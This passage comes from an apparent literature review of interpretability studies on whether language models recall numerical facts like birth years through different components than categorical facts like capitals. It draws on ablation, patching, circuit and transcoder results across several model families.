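Here $x_m$ is one number from the head's output, and $\Delta W_m$ is the weight the probe gives that number in favouring the predicted relation over the others. They ranked the heads by the absolute size of this score and counted how many were needed to reach 95% of the total. Precision was lower for relations that needed more heads.

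The results don't establish that facts with many possible answers use more of the model. The probe identifies the relation, such as "mother", not the answer, so a model might recall the mother's name with a few heads even if the probe draws on many. Popovič and Färber describe concentration as a property of the trained probe, not of the model. They also correlated answer range and head count separately with precision, and two quantities can both correlate with a third without correlating with each other.

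None of the 16 relations has a year or a quantity as its answer. If answer range did matter, numerical relations would not all behave alike. People born since the year 1000 have only about a thousand possible birth years, fewer than the number of ranks or sports in Wikidata, while populations can take many more values. Birth years should then behave like ranks or sports, and populations more like categorical relations with very large ranges.

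### More than one route to the same fact

Concentration measures also assume that a model has one set of components for recalling a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that many facts have at least two such sets. They studied which layers must process the subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

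For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the earliest layer at which they could freeze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". They then tried skipping earlier layers. The layers they kept processed Merkel's name as usual, while the skipped ones received activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. At each step they skipped as many layers as they could, which left a short path of layers that could still produce the answer.

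| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the input embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

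Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by letting the search continue into later layers. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. They suggest that this kind of distributed processing explains why editing a fact can work outside the layers where tracing locates it, since an edit can succeed at any step the fact has to pass through.

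The search was greedy, so it probably missed other paths. It is also unclear whether models use the alternative paths without intervention. The depth of these paths depends partly on the method. When the researchers stopped feeding information about Bill Gates into the skipped layers, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, although their length hardly changed.

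Still, redundancy on this scale is a serious problem for ablation counts, because a fact with spare routes can survive many ablations even if the model normally uses only a few components to recall it. If birth years had fewer spare routes than capitals, the model would fail to recall them after fewer ablations. They would then look more concentrated, even if ordinary recall involved as many components for both.

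Hochman and colleagues also found that, in some cases, a broad relation such as a place's continent needed fewer layers than a specific one such as a company's headquarters. That would fit an effect of answer range, since there are few continents. But this evidence is anecdotal, because the order of the relations differed between the two models and between the main and alternative paths. Their data almost certainly contains no years, because they kept only facts with single-token answers and both models split a four-digit year into several tokens.

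### What could produce a gap between years and names

None of these studies compares how concentrated numerical and categorical recall are. Venkatesh has the most suitable data, because his facts include the year World War II ended and the year of the first iPhone alongside capitals and currencies, but he reports one ablation count for all of them. Separate counts for the two kinds of fact in Pythia would be a useful first step. Qwen would be harder to use, because it splits years into digits and the first digit is a poor test of recall.

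Architecture alone can't produce a gap between years and names within one model, since the same heads and layers are available for both. But comparing years in Pythia with capitals in Qwen could easily produce a false gap, because the architectures differ. The same mixture of facts gave counts of 50 and one in different model families, so differences between families could outweigh any effect of the kind of answer.

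Answer range could produce a gap within a single model, but the evidence for this is weak, and difficulty seems at least as likely a cause. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years in the worst cases, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Among founding years, those of journals were easier than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because citations are full of dates, while those of towns and other places were harder.

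In the Pythia results, four ablations caused 80% damage on the facts that Pythia-6.9B answered correctly, but it took 93 on the easier facts that the smaller Pythia models also answered correctly. The right answer led by a wider margin on the easier facts, so the model could lose more heads before another answer overtook it. Capitals might survive more ablations than founding years for the same reason. Founding years would then look more concentrated than capitals, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about digits predicts.

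Jang and colleagues come closest to removing this problem. They taught a single model invented capitals, currencies, founders, populations and birth years together. It learned all five relations almost equally well, with accuracies between 0.983 and 0.995 when the prompt matched the wording used in training. When they switched to the list format, as in "- Capital of X:", accuracy fell to 0.004 or less for the three categorical relations and to 0.038 for populations, but only to 0.344 for birth years. They attribute this exception to the model producing years more readily after a colon.

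In this respect, populations behaved much more like names than like birth years. The experiment didn't measure how many components each relation used, but the same models would be good for testing this. Their recall is almost perfect for every relation, so a difference in ablation counts would be harder to attribute to the years being learned less well.

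## What circuit studies of number tasks show about recalling a number

Counting the components a model uses for recall doesn't show what each one does. A model could use as many components to recall birth years as to recall capitals, even if some of them work only when the answer is a number. Circuit studies of numbers have mostly used tasks where the model calculates with, continues or compares numbers already in the prompt. Their results apply to recall only if the components they found respond to the answer being a number rather than to the task.

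### Late MLPs calculate

The experiments on GPT-J by Stolfo and colleagues were an early attempt to separate the two. Their figures of 40.2% for arithmetic, 8.7% for copying a number and 4.2% for factual recall are values of a measure they call relative importance. To calculate it, they patched the MLP in each layer at each token in turn and recorded its indirect effect. If $A$ is the full set of these MLPs and $S$ is a subset of them, the relative importance of $S$ is

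$$RI(S) = \frac{\sum_{z \in S} \log\left[1 + IE(z)\right]}{\sum_{z \in A} \log\left[1 + IE(z)\right]}$$

Here the subset is the MLPs in the second half of the layers at the final token. Suppose only three MLPs have any effect: a late one with an indirect effect of 99 and two early ones with 9 each. After adding 1 to each effect, the base-10 logarithms are 2, 1 and 1, so the late MLP has a relative importance of 50%, although it accounts for 85% of the raw effect. The logarithm stops one huge ratio from dominating the result, but as a consequence, 40.2% is not a share of the raw effect.

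A late MLP could matter in arithmetic because it carries the numbers in the question or because it produces the result. Stolfo and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by patching between questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. They repeated the comparison in other models, including Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic.

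| Model and questions | Relative importance of late MLPs, different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two numbers | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, two numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, two numbers | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, two numbers | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat, two numbers | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

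The late MLPs lost most of their importance when the result stayed the same, so they mainly add information about the result. In GPT-J, this happens around layers 19 and 20. The attention layers with the largest effects were much the same whether or not the result changed, which suggests that attention moves the numbers to the end of the prompt and the MLPs then compute the answer.

The last two rows are particularly useful because both have numbers as answers. Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B got fewer than 1% of the three-number questions right. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to about 40% and nearly doubled the importance of the late MLPs, most likely because the model had learned to do the calculation. However, part of the increase also appeared when the result stayed the same.

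In Stolfo and colleagues' copying prompts about Paul's items, the main effect was at the words for the item in question, with a smaller effect at the final token in layers 14 to 20. GPT-J was more accurate at this task (86.7%) than at arithmetic (67.8%), so a failure to produce numbers doesn't explain the late MLPs' low share of the effect.

### Do numbers and facts use the same neurons?

Two tasks could use the same MLP block but different parts of it, so Stolfo and colleagues looked inside layer 19, the late layer with the largest effect in every task. They patched each of the 4,096 numbers in the MLP's output separately, ranked these "neurons" by their average effect on each task, and compared the top 400. Two random rankings would share about 9.8% (400/4,096) of their top 400.

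| Tasks compared | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with numerals and with number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and copying a number | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |

The 50% overlap is striking because the model has to output different tokens in the two cases, such as "7" and "seven". The shared neurons probably relate more to the quantity or the calculation than to the output token.

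Arithmetic and copying share about 90 top neurons, compared with the 39 expected by chance. Both tasks had answers from 1 to 20, so some of these neurons might help the model produce a number in any task. They might equally help it read the numbers in the prompt, but a recall prompt like "Karl Popper was born in the year" contains no numbers.

The neurons ranked highest for arithmetic and for factual recall overlap no more than chance would predict, but this doesn't establish that numbers and names use separate neurons. Late MLPs at the final token have little effect on factual recall. If the effects of individual neurons on facts are tiny, their ranking could be mostly noise, and a noisy ranking would overlap with any other at about the chance rate. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap ignores the size of the effects. Their "neurons" are also positions in the MLP's output,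 not the units inside the MLP that compute it, so low overlap doesn't establish that the two tasks use different units.

The bigger problem is that all the facts were categorical. The six relations covered capitals (in both directions), places of birth, places of death, native languages and what something is a subclass of. One of the templates was a name followed by "was born in", which GPT-J could reasonably complete with a year, but the expected answer was a place. A template ending in "was born in the year" would have been a direct test. If a numerical answer were enough to engage the late MLPs, their relative importance for birth years should be well above 4.2%. Their relative importance was 8.7% for copying, so any increase would probably be modest.

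Even that test would miss any component that makes all numbers more likely, because with two birth-year prompts, as with two sums, the answer is a number in both runs. The arithmetic experiments do show that the late MLPs depend much more on the operation than on whether the answer is a number.

### Months share components with numbers

If the operation mostly determines which components a model uses, the model should use some of the same components to perform it on words that aren't numbers. Months are a good test because they are names that have an order. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months.

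In one of their prompts, Kyle was born in February, Bob in March and Grant in April, and the last sentence stops after "Madison was born in". The model should answer "May". The ending resembles a question about a fact, but the model has no fact about Madison to recall and only needs to continue the sequence of months.

To find the circuit for each task, Lan and colleagues took the model's heads and MLPs one at a time and replaced each one's output with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences, such as "8 1 4" instead of "1 2 3". If performance stayed above 80% of the original, they left the component out of the circuit. They went back and forth through the layers until they could remove nothing more.

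The three circuits had a core in common. Lan and colleagues propose that it works as follows, where head 9.1 means head 1 of layer 9:

1. Head 1.5 links words of the same kind, such as one month with another.
2. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence, but only if they are in order.
3. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the final position.
4. Head 9.1 attends mainly to the last member, such as "April", and favours the one that follows it.
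5. The MLP in layer 9 does most of the work of producing the next member.

The evidence for the last step is that the model's best guess was usually wrong until that MLP had acted. Removing it reduced performance by more than 90% on all three tasks. The effects of removing individual heads were smaller:

| Head removed from the circuit | Drop for numerals | Drop for number words | Drop for months |
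|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 19% | – |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The month task depended on heads 4.4 and 9.1 more than the numeral task did, so these heads are not reserved for numbers. In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, removing the head most like 9.1 reduced performance by 57% on numerals and 27% on months. Models therefore seem to differ in how much a component favours numbers over other ordered words.

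Lan and colleagues also removed the sequence components from Llama 2 7B and tested it on arithmetic. Removing the set they had identified using months made the model fail on all of their two-digit additions and 94% of their subtractions. Removing random sets made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. This suggests that calculation depends on components that also handle months, but the comparison may exaggerate how specialised those components are, because the random sets excluded any component shared by all three sequence circuits. Some of these shared components may be universal heads, which a model needs for almost any text. Checking whether the damaged model could still name the capital of France would help to rule this out.

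The months result suggests that a model may have components for things with an order, whether numerals or words, rather than one set for numbers and another for names. But the model needs head 9.1 in this task to get from "April" to "May", and recalling that Popper was born in 1902 doesn't involve moving one step along a sequence, so the result may not apply to recall.

### Choosing a later year

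Hanna and colleagues found the best-known circuit for processing years in GPT-2 small. When the model has to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732, attention heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, where the last few MLPs make years after 1732 more probable. Attention heads and MLPs have similar roles in arithmetic.

They also noted that similar tasks had similar circuits. As Lan and colleagues point out, though, they made this comparison only among number tasks.

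The way they score the model makes clear how far the task is from recall. If the start year ends in the digits $s$, and $p(y)$ is the probability of the ending $y$, the score is

$$PD = \sum_{y > s} p(y) - \sum_{y \leq s} p(y)$$

For a start year of 1732, any of the 67 endings from 33 to 99 counts as correct. A model gets the maximum score of 1 whether it spreads its probability evenly over all of them or puts it all on 99. By contrast, the prompt "Karl Popper was born in the year 19" has only one correct ending, "02".

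The two tasks also draw on different information. To find the greater-than circuit, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to one ending in 01, which makes almost any answer valid, and looked for components that responded to the change. Those components use a year given in the prompt, whereas a model recalling Popper's birth year has to retrieve it from its weights using his name.

Recalling a year and completing a greater-than prompt could still share some of the steps that produce the answer. Heinzerling and Inui found that the activation for a person's name includes a rough position on a line of birth years. If attention carried that position to the end of the prompt, the MLPs that favour years after 1732 might also help turn it into digits. The greater-than experiments don't test this, because every prompt supplies the year that the MLPs use.

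### Comparison without a numerical answer

A model can also compare years without producing one. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They chose this format over Hanna and colleagues' to find the comparison itself and avoid behaviour that resembles continuing a pattern. Each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

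They then swapped the two numbers, which changed the right answer, and patched the output of each attention head at the final position. Each score below is the share of the original difference between "Yes" and "No" that patching one head restored.

| Model | Top head | Second head | Third head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
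| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models make the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many components. The scores support this for Gemma but not really for Llama, where the top head stands out from the second more than it does in Qwen2.5-7B.

Their case for Llama depends more on where the answer first becomes visible. They used principal component analysis to plot the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In Qwen2.5-3B, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed before layer 24 and separated after it. In Llama, they were already separate at layer 13, two layers before its top head. But this method can miss information that lies in other directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both important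 heads in layer 24, so at least some of the computation happens earlier than the plots suggest.

The evidence that the Qwen heads matter is stronger. Pushing the output of either head in layer 24 along its main direction moved the model steadily towards "Yes" or "No" and often changed its answer. The layer also mattered for numbers with two, four or eight digits, so the mechanism isn't specific to years.

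None of these models had to produce a number, so the heads can't be part of a mechanism for writing one. They are more likely to be relevant to questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", where a model must recall two birth years before comparing them. Heads like these could do the comparison, but that wouldn't explain how the model retrieved the years.

### Comparison and recall in the same model

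In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied both comparison and factual recall in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their twelve tasks include greater-than prompts about years and similar ones about prices. Two others ask which country a city is the capital of and which country a person is a citizen of. The remaining tasks cover professions, pronouns, verb agreement and keeping track of names or colours in the prompt.

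Their method does not need matched pairs of prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, they wrote five paraphrases and calculated the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Averaging over the paraphrases removes much of the effect of wording. They then grouped the weights by layer, separating attention from MLPs, and found the few directions in each group that accounted for 95% of the gradients' squared size. A component scores highly if it contributes a lot to these directions and its group's gradients are consistent across examples.

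To compare tasks $s$ and $t$, they measured how far a component's directions coincide:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert (U^s)^\top U^t \rVert_F^2}{\min(\rho^s, \rho^t)}$$

The columns of $U^s$ and $U^t$ are the directions for the two tasks, and $\rho^s$ and $\rho^t$ are how many directions each task has. If each task has only one, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at right angles.

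This let them sort components into those that many tasks use, those that a family of related tasks uses and those specific to one task. As a check, they restricted the residual stream to the directions of a chosen set of components and measured the "lift", the resulting change in the right answer's lead over a wrong one. These are the main results for comparison and recall:

| Components | Comparing years | Comparing prices | Capital to country | Person to country |
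|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small** | | | | |
| Two comparison heads | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| One recall component | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Nine components shared by many tasks | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Five comparison heads | 1.01 | 0.19 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| One recall head | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Nine components shared by many tasks | −0.04 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

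In GPT-2 small, the comparison heads help with comparison but not recall, and the recall component helps with recall but not comparison. This resembles a double dissociation, although the experiments restricted the residual stream rather than removing components. However, the two tasks differ in what the model has to do as well as in whether the answer is a number. The result would be the same if GPT-2 small used one component to recall both birth years and countries.

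The two heads are only the most task-specific part of what Zhang and colleagues describe as an exceptionally narrow circuit for comparison. The nine shared components have a much larger effect on the same prompts. A component used for both comparison and recall would probably count as shared, so sorting components this way makes tasks look more separate than their full circuits are. The sorting may also explain why the heads stand out in Zhang and colleagues' study while Hanna and colleagues give a large role to the final MLPs, if those MLPs also contribute to other tasks.

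One of the two comparison heads is 9.1, which Lan and colleagues found important for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. So even a head that looks specific to numerical comparison among these twelve tasks is also involved in processing months. Zhang and colleagues might have given it a broader label if their tasks had included more ordered words, such as days of the week.

The separation is less clean than their text suggests. They describe the effect of the comparison heads on each of the other ten tasks as about chance, but their results table marks four of those effects as significant, all negative. Two of the four are the small drops for countries described above. The text also attributes recall to two heads, while the table lists a single component. Another head, which they associate mainly with capitals, had a small but significant positive effect on comparing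 years.

### Is the recall component for facts or for countries?

Both of the recall tasks above have countries as answers. A third task, naming the profession of a famous person such as Hegel, also requires stored facts. If the recall component retrieved facts in general, it should help here too, but in GPT-2 small it slightly reduced the right answer's lead, by 0.11.

Zhang and colleagues found that the profession task resembled the pronoun tasks more than the country tasks in GPT-2 small, and did not closely resemble either group in Pythia-160M. "Factual recall" is therefore too broad a name for the component they found, which seems to retrieve or favour countries. The heads that Campregher and colleagues studied similarly respond to the type of answer.

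If GPT-2 small recalled birth years without the component it uses for countries, that would not show that years are special, because it also recalls professions without that component, and professions aren't numbers. To show that they are, years would have to differ from countries and professions by more than countries and professions differ from each other.

### The contrast in Pythia is weaker

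In Pythia-160M, comparing numbers appears to use five attention heads and MLPs in the last two layers, while a single head stands out for recalling countries. The evidence for comparison is poor, so this difference is not a reliable sign that processing numbers takes more components than recalling names. Pythia-160M's outputs differ so little between the original and altered greater-than prompts that the usual test of a circuit became unstable and gave impossible scores for every method, including random rankings of the heads.

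The five heads had a significant effect on comparing years, but not on comparing prices. The MLPs raised the right answer's lead by 0.55 for years, but this wasn't significant, and a random set of 22 components raised it by 0.46. The MLPs also raised it by at least 0.50 for verb agreement, so any contribution they make may have little to do with numbers.

The evidence for the recall head is stronger, since the head significantly improved both country tasks and had no clear effect on the others. But its label is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues classified it as specific to people's countries, yet it also helped with capitals. The component they classified as shared by the two country tasks had almost no effect on either.

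The contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, together with the results of Bhardia and colleagues, suggests that different models can carry out even a simple comparison in different ways. Individual attention heads can't be compared across the studies, because one scores the answers "Yes" and "No" and the other scores the digits of a year or price. But a finding about how widely number processing is spread across one model is unlikely to hold for all models, just as ablation counts for recall differ greatly between model families.

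Zhang and colleagues' method could be used to look quickly for a difference between recalled years and names, since analysing GPT-2 small takes a few minutes on one graphics card. An experimenter could add the birth years of the people already in the country task. If recalling these years used the comparison heads, this would suggest that some components serve numbers across very different tasks. If it used the component for countries, that would favour a shared recall mechanism. If it used neither, as seems to be the case for professions, testing years of death and founding dates would help show whether the model has components for years in general or only for birth years. The main obstacle is that GPT-2 small can probably recall few birth years correctly, so the experiment would need either people whose birth years and countries it gets right or a larger model.

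## When the year is in the question rather than the answer

Some questions about stored facts contain a year. The answer to "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, and changing the year to 2020 changes the answer to Juventus. The model uses the year to choose between clubs, but it retrieves a name. By contrast, "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in the year" specifies no year, and the model has to produce one, 1985.

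A researcher looking for the components that retrieve years could therefore find the wrong ones. A head that attends to "2010" and helps the model choose Real Madrid responds strongly to years, and removing it makes the model worse at facts about particular years. Neither result shows that the head retrieves dates, and it may do nothing to help the model when the answer is a year, such as 1985.

### Temporal heads

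Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that handle facts that change over time. They studied the chat models Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). They built separate circuits for 1999, 2004 and 2009, using athletes' teams, countries' presidents, companies' chief executives and national defence budgets.

To build a circuit, they contrasted the right answer for one year with the right answer for another. They then scored each connection $e$ between components by how much the model needs it for the answer $o_T$ that is right in year $T$:

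$$S(e, T) = \log p(o_T \mid s, r, T) - \log p_{-e}(o_T \mid s, r, T)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $p_{-e}$ the probability without the connection. They kept connections that scored above 0.1, meaning that removing one would cut the answer's probability by about a tenth or more.

Park and colleagues also built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the number of sides of a shape. In Llama 2, heads 15.0 and 18.3 appeared in almost every circuit for changing facts and in none for stable facts. The equivalent heads were 17.15 in Qwen and 10.13 in Phi-3. The researchers call these temporal heads. To test them, they set the heads' outputs to zero and measured the probability of the right answer among a set of candidates. They also ran TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz scored by how closely the words of the model's answer match the correct answer.

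| Model | Time-specific facts | Time-invariant facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is selective, but the prompts about stable facts contain no year, so removing a head that reads years should not affect them. A prompt such as "In 1999, the capital of France was" would be a better control, because it contains a year that doesn't affect the answer. The drops in Llama and Qwen are also small, and the results include no comparison with removing random heads.

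An editing experiment gives better evidence that the heads matter. Park and colleagues took a head's activation from prompts where the model got a year's fact right and added it to a prompt where the model got the same year wrong. In one case, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in 2009. They tried every head, and the best were head 18.3 in Llama 2, which corrected the most answers, and head 17.15 in Qwen. The method barely worked in Phi-3.

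The heads also respond to dates described in words rather than digits. When Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", the same heads appeared in the circuits, although their scores were lower and sometimes fell below the usual threshold. It is less clear that the model converts the description into a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested OLMo 2 models on phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026, and found that the models favoured the past tense even for events after their training data ended.

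### Numbers as answers to questions about a year

Three of the changing relations that Park and colleagues tested have numeric answers, as does one of the stable relations. The results for individual relations show a different pattern from the averages.

| What the prompt asks for | Llama 2 7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names, with a year in the prompt** | | | |
| Athlete's team | 41.9 → 40.0 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 24.4 → 24.8 |
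| Country's president | 80.7 → 75.6 | 57.2 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 69.6 |
| Company's chief executive | 27.5 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 16.6 | 30.8 → 30.7 |
| Country's highest-grossing film | 23.1 → 9.4 | 16.7 → 10.8 | 21.4 → 21.6 |
| **Numbers, with a year in the prompt** | | | |
| Defence budget | 13.5 → 13.3 | 11.5 → 10.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
| GDP | 10.4 → 10.7 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 12.2 → 11.7 |
| Inflation rate | 10.8 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 13.5 → 11.8 |
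| **Numbers, with no year in the prompt** | | | |
| Number of sides of a shape | 68.5 → 68.1 | 69.4 → 69.3 | 68.3 → 69.1 |

In Llama 2, ablation lowered the average for the four relations with names by 6.7 points and the average for budgets, GDP and inflation by only 0.5. But guessing would score about 9% if the candidates were a country's figures for the eleven years from 1999 to 2009, so Llama and Qwen could hardly retrieve these numbers even before ablation. The small drop is therefore not evidence that the heads help only with names.

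Phi-3 is the exception, because its score for defence budgets fell from 73.7 to 11.5. This relation accounts for nearly all of the model's average loss. Across the other six, the average drop was only 0.7 points. The smallest model's high initial score on defence budgets is surprising, because its GDP score was close to chance. Its circuits for budgets also contained only two or three components, even after Park and colleagues lowered the threshold. The result needs repeating before it can support any claim about numerical recall.

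The number of sides is more informative for comparing numbers with names. All three models answered these questions fairly well, and removing the temporal heads changed their scores by less than one point. So recalling a number doesn't always require these heads. But the number of sides is small, and the shape's name often indicates it, as in "triangle". None of the relations has a year, such as a birth year, as its answer.

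### Searching at the year's own tokens

MLPs also respond to years in the prompt. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) studied this response using transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate an MLP with more interpretable units called features. They used questions such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" and looked only at features active on the year's tokens.

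In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features, mostly in layers 4 to 7, were active for every year from 2020 to 2024. Some responded to four-digit years in general. Pushing all 31 to negative values reduced the score for questions about 2020 from 0.908 to 0.381, while doing the same to 31 random features reduced it to 0.736. With the year features pushed negative, the model often stopped giving the answer for the year in the question.

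In Gemma and a small Llama model, the same intervention did not harm performance on commonsense questions or school mathematics problems. In Qwen3-4B, however, the mathematics score fell from 0.515 to 0.310 and the commonsense score from 0.572 to 0.457. At least in that model, features that respond to years seem to have other uses too.

Govindan and colleagues' search could not have found features that retrieve a birth year. The prompt "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in the year" has no year tokens, so any such features would have to be active on his name or at the end of the prompt, which the search did not cover. Park and colleagues' search has a similar limitation, because it contrasts answers for different years, which favours components that respond to the year in the question.

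### Two routes from the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), Niwa, Kaneko and Inui traced how a year in the prompt changes the answer. Their prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", preceded by five completed examples about other subjects. They used facts from 2010 to 2020 and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. They kept only subjects for which a model gave correct answers that differed between at least two of the years.

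They first stopped different parts of the prompt from attending to the year, across nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking this attention from the subject's tokens lowered the right answer's probability mainly in the early to middle layers. Blocking it from the final token had an effect from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from the rest of the relation, such as "played", made little difference. So the year affects the answer by two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the end of the prompt.

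#### Through the subject

To study the route through the subject, Niwa and colleagues copied the activation at the subject's last token from one prompt into another that differed only in the year, such as from the 2010 Ronaldo prompt into the 2020 one. This patch raised the score of the answer for the copied year, lowered the score of the original answer and barely changed the scores of the answers for other years.

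The year could have this effect by adding the same "2010" vector to everyone's name. To test this, Niwa and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the two years over other subjects and added it to the subject's activation. The actual activation recovered 24–38% of the difference between the two prompts, while the average vector recovered at most 10%. By the middle layers, then, the model has mostly combined the year with the particular person. The birth-year directions described earlier, in contrast, are shared by many people.

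The final token must then extract the answer from the subject's activation. Niwa and colleagues ranked heads by how much their attention to the subject changed when the relation changed, compared with when only the year changed. They then removed only what the top 10% of heads carried from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt.

| Heads whose reading of the subject was removed | Prompts that lost the right top answer |
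|---|---|
| Relation-sensitive heads | 52–67% |
| Time-sensitive heads | 2–5% |
| Random heads with similar-sized contributions to the relation-sensitive ones | 8–12% |

The low figure for time-sensitive heads is compatible with Park and colleagues' results. Niwa and colleagues chose these heads because their attention to the subject changed with the year. The test removed only what those heads read from the subject, so a head that mainly reads the year could have kept working.

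The relation-sensitive heads fit the single-pathway view well. The year changes what is in the subject's activation, and heads that respond to the relation then extract a club or a job from it, much as they would without a year in the prompt.

#### Directly to the end of the prompt

To isolate the direct route, Niwa and colleagues replaced what the final token receives from the year in one prompt with what it receives from the year in the other. They scored the result on the logit scale that Zhang and Nanda prefer, where 1 is full recovery. If Real Madrid's logit is 4 below Juventus's in the 2020 prompt and 4 above it in the 2010 prompt, a replacement that leaves it 0.8 below in the 2020 prompt recovers 3.2 of the 8-point difference, for a score of 0.4.

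The MLPs at the final token accounted for a recovery of 0.37 to 0.49. When Niwa and colleagues held their outputs fixed, the recovery fell to at most 0.01. The information that attention carries from the year therefore has almost no direct effect on the choice between clubs, and the upper MLPs turn it into a preference for one of them.

The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 also brings a year to the end of the prompt, where late MLPs use it to favour certain years as answers. Here the answers are names, so finding that late MLPs respond to a year is poor evidence that they produce years.

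#### How the routes combine

Niwa and colleagues next allowed the model to use only one route at a time. The sum of the separate benefits was within 5% of the joint benefit in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. Together, the two routes provided 69–90% of the benefit of leaving all attention to the year intact. In 73–82% of the cases where at least one route helped, both did.

The balance depends on the relation. The route through the subject provided 64–75% of the combined benefit for positions a person held, but only 20–46% for sports teams. Both relations have names or titles as answers and both prompts contain a year, so this difference gives some support to the view that mechanisms divide by relation. The other relations that Niwa and colleagues describe, including employers and owners, also have names or titles as answers, so the experiments provide no evidence about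 numerical answers.

The year also has to come before the subject for the subject's tokens to attend to it, so the route through the subject may not exist in a question like "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?" Niwa and colleagues tested only one word order.

### Using a year and producing one in the same model

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* comes closer to comparing a year in the prompt with a year as the answer. In one task, a model continues "In 1960 there" with a verb, and the tense shows whether it treats 1960 as past. In the other, it completes prompts such as "Current year:" with a year.

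Disabling attention or MLPs at one token at a time in OLMo 2 7B affected the choice of tense most at the year's tokens. When the task was to state the current year, the important tokens and layers changed with the wording, and the first token was often the most influential even when it had nothing to do with time.

They also edited the weights of OLMo 2 1B to change the year it treats as current to each of eight targets, ranging from 1988 to 2223. Edits aimed at the year the model states hit every target, but the year implied by its choice of tense stayed between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at tense moved the implied year to within six years of each target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

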